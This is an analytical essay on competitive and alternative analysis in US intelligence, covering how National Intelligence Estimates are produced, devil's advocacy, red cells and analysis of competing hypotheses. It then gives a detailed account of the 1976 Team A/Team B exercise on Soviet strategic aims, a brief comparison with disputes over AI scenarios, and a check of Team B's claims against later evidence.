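# Competitive and alternative analysis in intelligence, and what it teaches about disputes over AI scenarios

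## What competitive and alternative analysis are, and how an estimate can be judged

Intelligence services use competitive analysis and alternative analysis to test their own judgments. In competitive analysis, two or more teams separately judge the same question from the same evidence. Alternative analysis is the wider term for any deliberate effort to test a prevailing judgment by developing other readings of the evidence. It may be done by a rival team, a critic assigned to object, or one analyst with a table of hypotheses. US interest in both dates mainly from the 1970s. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked for an automatic challenge to the consensus after the agencies failed to foresee that war. Congress wrote alternative analysis into law in 2004,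 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

Reformers have usually turned to these practices after a failure, reasonably thinking that somebody should have objected. Less attention has gone to whether organised objection helps. Much alternative analysis belongs to a family of step-by-step methods called structured techniques. RAND, a US research institute, found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether these techniques improve the quality of their work.

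### How agencies write a National Intelligence Estimate

Much of the opposition has targeted the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). An NIE is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question, with any dissents recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* ranks it as the most formal level of US strategic analysis. NIEs are forward-looking and cover foreign developments, leaving comparisons of US and foreign forces to others.

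The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside specialists under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the process. *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 Belfer Center memo by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, describes the steps. A senior official or congressional leader asks for an estimate. The national intelligence officer for the subject then writes terms of reference, a paper that sets the questions, the drafters and the timetable, and circulates it to the agencies for comment. Analysts write a draft, and the council criticises it before it goes out to the agencies. In the next stage, called coordination, agency representatives go through the text together line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgment. They also check the quality of the sources with the officers who collected the intelligence. Finally, the heads of the agencies,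 sitting as the National Intelligence Board, approve the document, and the council sends it to senior officials and Congress.

Producing an estimate normally takes several months and can take more than a year. According to OODA Loop, work on the 2007 estimate of the terrorist threat to the US homeland began with roundtables in October 2006, reached a full draft in May and ended with the board's approval on 21 June. The agencies had about four weeks to produce the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

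The law provides for an NIE to include alternate views where the council considers them appropriate, so an agency that disagrees can put its own reading on record. Such differences traditionally appear in a footnote, though the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme set them out in the main text. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), a memo rather than a full NIE, shows which claim is disputed and by whom. It covers the Venezuelan government's ties to the gang Tren de Aragua. Most agencies did not believe reports that the country's leaders were directing or enabling the gang's migration to the United States. According to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, the FBI accepted the overall assessment but held that some Venezuelan officials did help gang members to migrate.

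The system works only if agencies take part. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, amid tension with the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that fewer reports combining the agencies' views appeared as a result. By November 2026 the CIA had resumed co-authoring some of the assessments.

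### Why critics distrust the consensus

Coordination is meant to catch errors, and it usually improves a draft. Jack Davis, who had half a century of experience at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, acknowledged this in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), but he also described how coordination obscured an unusual argument. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that the familiar obstacles no longer ruled out German reunification. Colleagues each asked for small changes to correct overstatements and misreadings. A senior reviewer then cut nearly all of the argument from the key judgments. Nobody suppressed the paper, but what was new in it appeared only deep in the text.

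Davis thought that groupthink, the tendency of a small, like-minded group to reinforce its own confidence, described few of the intelligence failures he had seen, though critics often blame it. Those failures mostly involved large numbers of analysts from different offices, many of them fond of argument. Sherman Kent, then the chief of estimates, reckoned that at least a thousand people contributed directly or indirectly to the 1962 judgment that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba. If Davis is right, the agencies already had people willing to argue, and adding one more would not by itself have prevented the failures.

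The Cuban estimate also illustrates mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary reasons as one would oneself. Many of the analysts had studied the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for years, but they filled the gaps in their knowledge with what seemed sensible to them. The CIA later learned that Khrushchev thought he was less likely to lose power by ignoring US warnings than by rejecting his military's demands for a costly effort to reduce the American nuclear lead.

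Another worry is anchoring, in which analysts start from the last estimate and change it too little. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the drafters of an NIE are usually the same analysts whose earlier work it draws on, so the job is mainly compiling old judgments and debating points of disagreement. Reopening a phrase that took days to negotiate takes a lot of work, and Davis observed that some analysts would rather not draw attention to information that does not fit it. Uncertainty can also be lost when analysts base a new judgment on an old one. Senate investigators found a few significant instances of this "layering" in the 2002 Iraq estimate. If a conclusion needs three judgments to hold, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51 per cent.

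Agencies value experts' expectations, which are based on past events, because they are usually right. When US intelligence managers debated a permanent devil's advocate in 1974 and 1975, George Carver, who oversaw the national intelligence officers, objected that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume they always are. If the agreed view is right nine times in ten, a challenger who always opposes it will be wrong just as often, and readers who give both equal weight will end up worse informed than before. A challenge is useful only if it helps readers recognise when the agreed view is wrong.

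### Four ways of organising opposition

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook of structured techniques, lists four contrarian techniques: devil's advocacy, "Team A/Team B", "what if?" analysis, and the analysis of unlikely events with large effects. In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best case for an alternative to the dominant view. Team A/Team B is for questions on which analysts already hold two or more strong views, which separate teams then argue. The name comes from a 1976 exercise on Soviet strategic forces. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote on the psychology of analysis, thought the structured debate useful but the name unfortunate, because the original exercise reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

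Members of competing teams usually believe what they argue, whereas a devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever he or she believes. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, a senior intelligence official, reported that one of his staff had played this role at a meeting of China analysts. Graham suggested adding an annex with a clearly labelled "artificial" dissent to estimates that passed unanimously year after year. Some of the managers whom the intelligence staff consulted that year disliked the artificiality. They argued that a role-player drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone in the room knows that it is a role. One national intelligence officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary position that the agencies had no basis for thinking correct. Authentic dissent means arguing against the prevailing view because one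 believes it is wrong, as the FBI did on Venezuela. It avoids the charge of play-acting, but managers cannot schedule it.

A red cell is a small standing group that writes unconventional or contrarian analysis, sometimes from the adversary's point of view. Its papers are not meant to become the agreed estimate. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, ordered that one be set up to provoke thought and leave authoritative assessment to others.

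An analyst can use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) without opposing sides. The analyst lists rival hypotheses, rates each item of evidence against all of them, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* emphasises diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is much more likely if one hypothesis is true than if its rivals are. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but does little to identify the illness. Heuer complained that analysts ordinarily choose a favourite explanation and collect support for it, without noticing that most of the support fits the rival explanations equally well.

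| Practice | Who argues | Does the arguer believe the case? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive analysis | Two or more separate teams | Usually | Rival estimates from the same evidence |
| Devil's advocacy | A person or office with the assignment | Not necessarily | A case against the prevailing view |
| Red cell | A small standing group | Not necessarily | Provocative papers outside the agreed estimate |
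| ACH | Nobody takes a side; analysts compare hypotheses | The question does not arise | A table of evidence and a ranking of hypotheses |

People use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. For instance, the 2004 law gives "red team analysis" as the common name for all alternative analysis.

### Possibility, likelihood and conditional estimates

Opposed analysts sometimes disagree less than they appear to, because they are making different kinds of estimate. For example, they could make three kinds about a house on a river below a dam. "The cellar could flood this winter" is a possibility estimate, which describes what could happen without giving a probability. "The chance of a flood this winter is about 5 per cent" is a likelihood estimate, which gives the probability of an outcome. "If the operators open the dam gates, the cellar will very probably flood" is a conditional estimate,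 which describes what follows if some earlier event occurs.

All of these can be true of the same house. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the operators open the gates, and the cellar has a 90 per cent chance of flooding if they do and a 1 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance of a flood is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545, or about 5 per cent. An owner who hears only the conditional estimate will expect a flood, while one who hears only the overall figure may not think to phone the dam.

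The owner cannot decide what to do from the possibility estimate alone. If sandbags cost £100 and would prevent £5,000 of damage, they are worth buying at a 5 per cent risk, where the expected loss is £250, but not at a 1 per cent risk, where it is £50. In separate views printed with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Senator Gary Hart similarly wanted intelligence estimates to give a best judgment of what was likely as well as a catalogue of what an adversary might do.

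Low probabilities still matter when the stakes are high. According to the CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations*, an analyst who calls something unlikely usually means the odds are about three to one against it and is ready to move on, but a policymaker may think a one-in-four chance is well worth pursuing. A former estimates official whom Marchio quotes offered a sensible compromise in which analysts commit to a judgment as firmly as the evidence permits and add a worst-case analysis when the less likely outcome would be very serious.

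### Three tests, and the limits of a sound process

Three tests apply to any case of opposed analysis, and a case can pass one and fail the others. The tests are whether the estimate moved towards the truth, whether the exercise exposed hidden assumptions, and whether decision makers used the result well.

The test of accuracy requires the judgment before the challenge, the judgment after it, and the facts as they later emerged. Assessors often do not apply it fully. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, examining the 1976 exercise, declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union and dealt mainly with procedure. Senator Malcolm Wallop replied that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. Wallop was right that accuracy matters most, but in 1978 the Soviet Union still held much of the evidence needed to determine which side was right.

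The kind of estimate also affects how well it can be tested against the facts. A dry winter does not refute the claim that the cellar could flood, so an estimate of what is possible is very hard to prove wrong. A dry winter also does little to confirm or refute a forecast of 5 per cent. Only a long run of forecasts can check that figure. About one in twenty of the events that a forecaster rates at 5 per cent should happen. The conditional estimate is not tested if the dam gates stay shut.

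An exercise can expose a hidden assumption without changing the conclusion. Davis thought challenge analysis was useful even when analysts re-examined their argument and kept their original judgment, as they usually did. In October 1973 CIA analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had rebuilt its air force. Egypt planned instead to counter Israeli aircraft with Soviet-supplied missiles. A challenger could have helped without predicting the war, by stating the assumption about the air force plainly and asking what evidence would overturn it. Any critic can list assumptions, so the test of an exercise should be whether it exposes one that the conclusion depends on and that somebody could check.

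Analysts have little control over how decision makers use an estimate. O'Neill (2026) argued in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* that the failure at each stage on Iran lay in the president's decisions, not the agencies' analysis. Sometimes analysts and decision makers are both at fault. In late 1990, US intelligence assessments predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against authorising the war largely because of these predictions, but the ground war ended in days. A former staff member complained that the Senate's intelligence committee had never received an assessment of US forces against Iraqi ones. Opposed estimates add another difficulty, because a reader given two can choose the one that suits them.

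An estimate can be wrong even when the analysis was good. An analyst who makes ten independent judgments, each rightly held with 75 per cent confidence, should expect two or three to be wrong and has only about a 6 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Adversaries also hide facts and plant false ones, so careful analysts may all reach the wrong answer. Davis proposed a way of assigning blame that allows for this. Analysts are at fault if they neglected a regular method that would have produced a sound judgment. Managers are at fault if other priorities kept such a method out of regular use, and leaders are at fault if politics did. Where no available method would have worked, Davis blamed history. Critics tend to forget that last possibility because people who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done. Careless work can also produce a correct estimate by luck, since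 a team that always predicts the worst will be right whenever the worst happens.

Disputes over the future of artificial intelligence raise the same questions. An AI scenario is a written account, often with dates, of how AI and its effects might unfold over several years, with later events following from earlier ones. *AI 2027*, for example, describes extremely rapid progress, while the essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts the slower spread typical of earlier inventions. Writers on each side work from much the same public evidence, as competing teams do, and they believe what they argue. No council coordinates their work or records exactly where they differ. Readers have to work out whether a passage describes something possible, something probable, or something that would follow if, say, AI systems took over most AI research. Detail makes this harder, because each added event can make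 a story more vivid while making it less likely that the whole story comes true.

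## Team A and Team B, 1976: how the exercise was set up and what each side argued

In 1976 George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let three panels of outsiders read the secret evidence behind a major estimate and argue with its conclusions. The estimate, NIE 11-3/8, was the intelligence agencies' annual assessment of the Soviet nuclear forces that could reach the United States. Senator Gary Hart thought it could affect tens of billions of dollars of defence spending. The agencies' estimators became known as Team A and the outsiders as Team B.

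### Too many missiles, then too few

The exercise grew out of a long run of bad forecasts. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's history of the CIA's work on the subject, recounts that in December 1957 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961, when it turned out to have four. Satellite photographs dispelled this "missile gap" in 1961, and the agencies soon began to underestimate the Soviet force instead. It stood at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965. National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 11-8-64 found no reason to believe that Moscow wanted to match the American total and projected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. The agencies did not predict until 1968 that the Soviet Union would shortly overtake the United States in ICBM launchers.

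The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal review by intelligence staff, traced the low forecasts to reasoning that had looked sensible at the time. The missiles then going into service were becoming obsolete and other programmes were competing for resources, so the estimators concluded missile building would slow down. They had theories about why it would stop but little data on what limited the Soviet arms industry. Their expectations about Soviet aims also affected the forecasts. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the board that then oversaw the estimates did not believe the Soviet Union could realistically hope for decisive superiority.

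The estimators may therefore have misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted, how long Soviet factories could keep building, or both. Team B later treated these errors mainly as proof that the estimators had misjudged Soviet aims.

The suspicion that Soviet aims went well beyond deterrence was old by 1976. In February 1960 the chief of Air Force intelligence dissented from the estimate, arguing that Soviet leaders sought enough superiority to coerce or destroy the United States. Garthoff found the same dissent in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. But the Air Force had also made the worst overestimate. In June 1961 it predicted up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a total the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

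### How the advisory board got its experiment

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and public figures, reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the White House. In June 1975 Henry Kissinger suggested that the board send the president its views on strategic estimates, according to a note written to him, *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB Thursday, August 7, 1975* (Ober, 1975). On 8 August the board's chairman, George W. Anderson Jr., told President Ford that the 1974 estimate was "seriously misleading" (*Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, Anderson, 1975).

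Much of Anderson's complaint was that the estimators were too confident. They had stated firmly that for the next ten years the Soviet Union was extremely unlikely to think it could prevent devastating American retaliation. Anderson replied that the evidence was conflicting, often flimsy and in places missing. For example, experts interpreted inconclusive data on the accuracy of Soviet missiles in different ways, and the estimators had averaged the best and worst cases. If the more worrying interpretation was right, the effect on a target would be like increasing the explosive power almost tenfold. Anderson had a good point, because the average of two rival interpretations may describe a missile that neither group of experts believes exists. But in all his main examples, the threat might be greater than the agencies thought.

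He suggested commissioning separate, competing analyses of the most critical questions. He also suggested asking the agencies for both their best case that the United States faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. This second approach gave the two possibilities equal treatment, but nobody used it for the question of Soviet aims.

William Colby, Bush's predecessor, resisted. Speaking for the heads of all the agencies, he proposed that the board first look at the 1975 estimate, which was already under way. The CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975) records that in December officials told the board their judgments had changed little since the previous year, but the overall picture was more pessimistic. They still thought the Soviet Union almost certainly could not prevent devastating retaliation in the next ten years. The board found weaknesses in this estimate too.

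Colby also commissioned an in-house study of how past estimates had performed on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives, but the result damaged his case. In his memoir *Team B* (1986), Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led the panel on objectives, quotes the board's executive secretary as recalling that the study was so condemnatory that Bush had "absolutely no option" but to agree to an outside challenge. The board renewed its request in April 1976, and by June it and Bush had agreed on the rules. The outsiders would see the same data as the agencies and finish in time to influence the December estimate. Bush would run the exercise himself, although the board had first wanted the National Security Council in charge.

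### Three panels and a one-sided question

The air-defence and missile-accuracy panels worked on narrow technical questions. They met the objectives panel on 9 September, and the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a file that includes minutes of several meetings, records some of their views. Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy panel, thought that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the agencies estimated, but conceded that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. For the air-defence panel, Charles Lerch and Jim Drake argued that American bombers would have great difficulty getting through. Drake estimated that 10 to 15 per cent might survive. Both said that there was more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

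"Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet objectives. Pipes's associates on it were William Van Cleave, a strategist who had worked on arms negotiations; Thomas Wolfe of RAND; and two retired generals, John Vogt and Daniel Graham. Graham had proposed in 1974 adding "artificial" dissents to unanimous estimates, but he believed in the dissent he argued on this panel. The advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

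Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the members were to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimators thought, and if so, to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. It also states that the organisers deliberately picked experienced analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. Nobody asked a matching panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were less threatening.

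Able advocates can usually make a good case for a position they already hold, so their success is only weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a panel of such advocates would produce a persuasive case 95 per cent of the time if Soviet aims were more threatening, and 80 per cent of the time if they were not. A reader who started at even odds should then raise the probability that Soviet aims were more threatening only to 54 per cent after the panel succeeded, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. Particular items in the panel's report might deserve more weight, but readers would have to examine them one by one.

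The panel's own minutes confirm that the members saw themselves as advocates. At their first meeting, on 18 August, they agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, among them that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their library of documents was not due to be complete until five days later. Critics would accuse the panel of reaching its conclusions before it saw the evidence, and Pipes answered by pointing to its work schedule. The minutes lend the charge some support, though several members knew the estimates well from government service. (Pipes also remembered the first meeting as taking place on 25 August.)

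The panel had twelve weeks, most members worked only a day or two a week, and its report concedes that the time was clearly insufficient. The members disagreed on some points. In September, Graham argued that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States reluctant to use its own. Another participant, whose name the censors removed, said that underestimates and overestimates came in cycles, but the final report charged that the estimates had "consistently" understated the Soviet effort.

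### What Team B argued

Team B began with how the agencies gathered intelligence. Satellites and listening devices produced "hard" data about weapons, while the evidence about Soviet purposes was "soft" and came from doctrine, speeches, military journals and history. The agencies trusted the hard data, and in Team B's judgment they had written more about each type of Soviet ICBM than about why the Soviet Union was building such a force.

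A count of missiles means little without knowing what they are for. Pipes later compared this to a man buying a knife, a purchase that means something different if he is a chef than if he leads a street gang. Team B argued that analysts who avoid the question of purpose still answer it without noticing, usually by assuming that the Soviets think as Americans do. It considered this mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest flaw in the estimates.

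The most important example was mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other even after being struck first. Many Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they thought nuclear weapons were useful only as a deterrent. Team B accused the estimators of attributing the same view to Soviet leaders. If Soviet leaders did hold that view, they would build until they had a secure deterrent, then welcome arms control and move money to civilian uses. Team B argued that Soviet military writers instead treated nuclear weapons as one of many means to political ends. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, and were seeking the greatest superiority they could get. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

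Team B also complained that the agencies judged each Soviet programme in isolation. Civil defence, hardened command posts, mobile missiles and anti-satellite weapons might each seem of limited importance, but anyone who dismissed them one at a time could miss the possibility that together they would help a country fight and survive a nuclear war. This is a sound warning about method, but the programmes add up to a war-winning plan only if they share that purpose, and whether they did was in dispute.

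The intelligence staff who checked these charges in early 1977 accepted many of them. They found mirror-imaging in the past estimates. The Soviet Union had considered assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, and analysts could have learned this from soft evidence available at the time. The staff agreed that the agencies rarely examined Soviet programmes together, though they blamed this partly on officials who had asked for separate studies. These concessions carry weight because the staff were reviewing their own colleagues. But they rejected Team B's suggestion that political sympathy for détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow, had led the drafters to play down the Soviet build-up. They also wrote that Team B's own account of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented".

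Mirror-imaging, where it occurred, did not always make the Soviet Union look less dangerous, and Garthoff gives examples of errors in both directions. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners, like American ones, would want a large fleet of tankers to refuel bombers on intercontinental missions. In 1954 they expected 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviet Union never acquired more than about 70. American analysts also regarded Europe and Asia as peripheral, and in 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, but it deployed 709. Team B was right that the estimators projected American thinking onto Moscow, but that did not by itself show that they had underestimated Soviet ambitions.

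Some of Team B's reasoning would also have been hard to disprove with any evidence. The team read Soviet risk-taking in the Middle East and Angola as a sign of growing aggressiveness, but attributed Soviet caution to military weakness. It took what Soviet leaders told their own people as their real intentions, and treated anything different they told Westerners in private as an attempt to influence foreign opinion. Each reading is plausible, and the one about caution predicts that Soviet leaders would take more risks as they grew stronger. In 1976, though, past caution could not show which side was right, because both sides could explain it.

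In places Team B argued about what nobody could rule out instead of what was probable. The estimators doubted that the Soviet Union would learn to find and destroy American missile submarines. Team B answered that this judgment was open to technical challenge and that an error would have profound implications. It also wrote that the evidence did not support an "indisputable conclusion" that Moscow had lost interest in missile defence, but almost no conclusion in intelligence is indisputable. These were estimates of what was possible, so they could not show that the agencies' estimates of what was likely were wrong.

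### What the estimators held

NIE 11-3/8-76, which Bush signed on 21 December 1976, recorded disagreement over Soviet aims. Military intelligence chiefs dissented because they saw a determined drive for superiority. The State Department's analysts dissented in the other direction because they doubted that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning force as a practical goal. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, Bush acknowledged that the work had brought out a wide range of views on a question with very little hard evidence. The memorandum accompanied a second estimate, NIE 11-4-77, in which the drafters unusually set out two lines of argument without assigning them to particular agencies.

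The agencies agreed on more than the public quarrel suggested. They accepted that the Soviet Union had never embraced mutual assured destruction, though its leaders recognised mutual deterrence as a present fact that would be very hard to change. They agreed that it sought military advantage and that its doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. They also thought its programmes had grown fairly steadily for two decades, without speeding up in the last few years.

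The teams disagreed mainly about what Soviet leaders thought they could achieve, which satellite photographs could not show. Team B held that Moscow considered decisive superiority a practical goal and expected to move closer to it over the next ten years. Team A held that Soviet leaders were too concerned about their weak economy, lagging technology and conflict with China to expect a war-winning capability, and were seeking advantages where they could find them.

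Pipes believed that his panel had transformed the estimate. When both teams briefed the advisory board on 2 December, he listened "with mounting disbelief" as Team A presented conclusions that agreed with his on all the essential points. Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, disputed Pipes's account in a published letter. He said that the estimates had been growing more pessimistic for several years because the Soviet build-up continued despite arms agreements, and that his team had accepted some of the outsiders' points without adopting their views. The Senate committee that investigated the exercise also rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

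The estimate written a year before Team B existed supports Stoertz. Its drafters had already asked whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of nuclear superiority, and Team B quoted the passage in its report, calling the admission gratifying. Pipes proposed comparing Team A's October draft with the final text. That would show how much the wording changed in the last two months, but not how much of the change was due to Team B, since the military dissenters inside the agencies had been pressing similar views for years.

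### The confrontation and the leaks

The teams exchanged drafts in late October and met on 5 November at CIA headquarters. Stoertz let his junior staff, some of them barely out of graduate school, open for Team A against generals, professors and former senior officials. By Pipes's account, one question from his side left Team A's first speaker with his mouth open, unable to answer. Pipes had reason to remember the meeting as a rout, but the Senate committee also faulted the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists against "prestigious and articulate" opponents.

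An analyst who argues poorly in front of a general may still be right about Soviet intentions. The committee found that the technical panels did better, with both sides engaging in give-and-take and contributing constructively to the estimate. They argued about questions such as missile accuracy, where one side could show the other a specific error. Neither side moved much on the broader issues of Soviet objectives.

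The exercise leaked before it was finished. The *Boston Globe* described it on 20 October, and the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page on 26 December. By then Jimmy Carter had won the presidency on promises to pursue a new arms agreement and trim the defence budget, so many commentators saw the exercise as an attempt to limit the new president's options. It had in fact been in preparation for more than a year, and its timetable followed that of the annual estimate. Kissinger, who had encouraged the board to write to Ford, now dismissed the exercise as an effort to "sabotage" the arms talks.

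Nobody established who leaked. At a meeting on 2 December, according to the CIA's minutes, Team B's members discussed how to get their report published legally, and Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort it and discredit them. Pipes gave the *Times* reporter an interview after a senior CIA official encouraged him to. The public heard a garbled version of an argument whose evidence remained secret, and people judged it largely by the motives they attributed to those making it.

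### The Senate inquiry and the separate views

In its February 1978 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and credited the B panels with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It objected mainly that the membership of the objectives panel had predetermined the outcome. It also found that supervision had been loose and that this panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates. The board and Bush had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, with broadly representative panels and stricter monitoring.

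Pipes replied that no official had ever limited his inquiry, and that correcting one estimate was little use if the agencies then went back to their old methods. The minutes partly support him. He told the first meeting that the board had given the panel no fixed mandate, and in September the board member in charge of the experiment approved both of the report's purposes. Pipes also complained that the committee had given the drafting to Harold Ford, a recent CIA retiree, and said that the staff removed personal accusations only after he, Graham and Nitze protested. This is a reason to read the committee's account with care, but its central finding does not depend on Ford, because Team B's own report describes the selection of like-minded members.

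Three senators added their own views. Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He argued that the board had found the estimates deficient because it disliked their conclusions, and that the agencies already had the right to dissent. Anderson's letter partly fits this account, since all his examples point towards a greater threat. But he also suggested that the agencies prepare the best case for reassurance, which a board that wanted only a bleaker estimate would have had no reason to do. Hart did not need to prove a motive, because a panel chosen for its opinions gives a lopsided answer even when everyone involved is sincere.

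Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B's one-sided membership. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 would have called for sceptics about the missile gap. This is a good argument for staffing a critique with committed opponents, because they look harder for mistakes. It works less well for an estimate of Soviet aims, since the organisers must know which way the agencies are wrong before they can pick the right challengers. In 1962 the organisers would have known this from satellite photographs. In 1976 they knew that the missile forecasts of the 1960s had been too low, but nobody had comparable proof about Soviet intentions, and the estimates had already become gloomier. A second panel of people who thought the agencies too alarmist would have guarded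 against overcorrection.

Malcolm Wallop, who wanted the estimates judged by their accuracy, argued that the record justified the direction of Team B's criticism. The estimators had said that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that it was unlikely to exceed the American number by much, then that it would not seek decisive superiority. The first two judgments had proved wrong, so he saw no reason to trust the third. Repeated errors in one direction are evidence of bias, and they justified a hard look at the estimators' assumptions. But the third judgment, unlike the first two, could not be checked by counting launchers, because it concerned what Soviet leaders hoped to do with them. By 1978 the committee could have checked ten years of numerical forecasts against the missiles actually deployed, but it published no such comparison.

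## Team A and Team B judged against the Soviet record

Much of the evidence that the senators lacked in 1978 has since appeared. Analysts counted the weapons that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, an American archive acquired technical records from Moscow, and retired Soviet officers described how they had planned for nuclear war. This evidence strongly contradicts Team B's claims about Soviet weapons, and Team A made some of the same mistakes. The evidence about Soviet intentions is more mixed.

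Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. He was not neutral, since in 1978 he had published a critique of the hard-line reading of Soviet intentions. But most of his verdicts depend on whether a weapon appeared and in what numbers, which leaves little room for bias. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) checked the American figures for missile accuracy against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

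### Forecasts and outcomes

| Subject | Team B's position in 1976 | What happened | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 | Forecast |
| Accuracy of the first missiles with independently aimed warheads | Better than the official 470 metres; later estimates used about 400 | 650 to 700 metres in Soviet records | Measurement |
| Mobile anti-missile system | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not | Forecast |
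| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The official forecast of a small programme was too low | No deployment | Forecast |
| SS-20 mobile medium-range missile | A third stage could quickly turn it into an intercontinental missile | No conversions | Possibility |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not restrain strategic forces | Growth of about 2 per cent a year from 1976, and almost none in weapons procurement | Forecast |

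Team B did worst on the Backfire, a medium bomber. The dispute was over whether the Soviets meant it for attacks on the United States or for targets nearer the Soviet Union. Team B wrote that it "clearly possesses intercontinental capability". According to Garthoff, the team considerably overestimated the bomber's range and predicted more than twice as many aircraft as the Soviet Union would acquire. The CIA had argued all along that the bomber was for use around the Soviet periphery, and the way the Soviets deployed it and trained its crews confirmed this.

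Team B's claims about the two mobile missiles deserve a more lenient judgment. The SS-20 shared two stages and its ground equipment with the SS-16, so conversion was possible, although nobody did it. Team B was wrong to present this as a serious concern without saying how likely it was. On the SS-16, the team was wrong about the outcome but closer to Soviet plans at the time. Podvig found that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union intended to deploy about 260 of them by 1985. The Soviet Union then judged the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in arms talks with the United States.

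Team B also noticed a real Soviet effort in civil defence but overstated its significance. The agencies had paid the subject little attention, and in their 1976 estimate they conceded that the Soviet programme was larger and better developed than they had thought. Team B believed that the shelters and evacuation plans were part of a Soviet plan to fight a nuclear war and survive as a viable country. CIA analysts later calculated that an American attack would promptly kill about 85 million people if the Soviet Union had made little preparation, and about 15 million if it had filled its shelters and evacuated its cities. Despite this difference, they doubted that the programme would tempt any Soviet leader to accept a high risk of war.

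Team B's best factual material was on military spending. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a total twice the American estimate, and the CIA raised its figure for the military's share of Soviet national output from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. Team B inferred that defence had almost absolute priority for resources and that the civilian economy was unlikely to restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future. But a heavy military burden could also be a sign that the economy was close to its limits.

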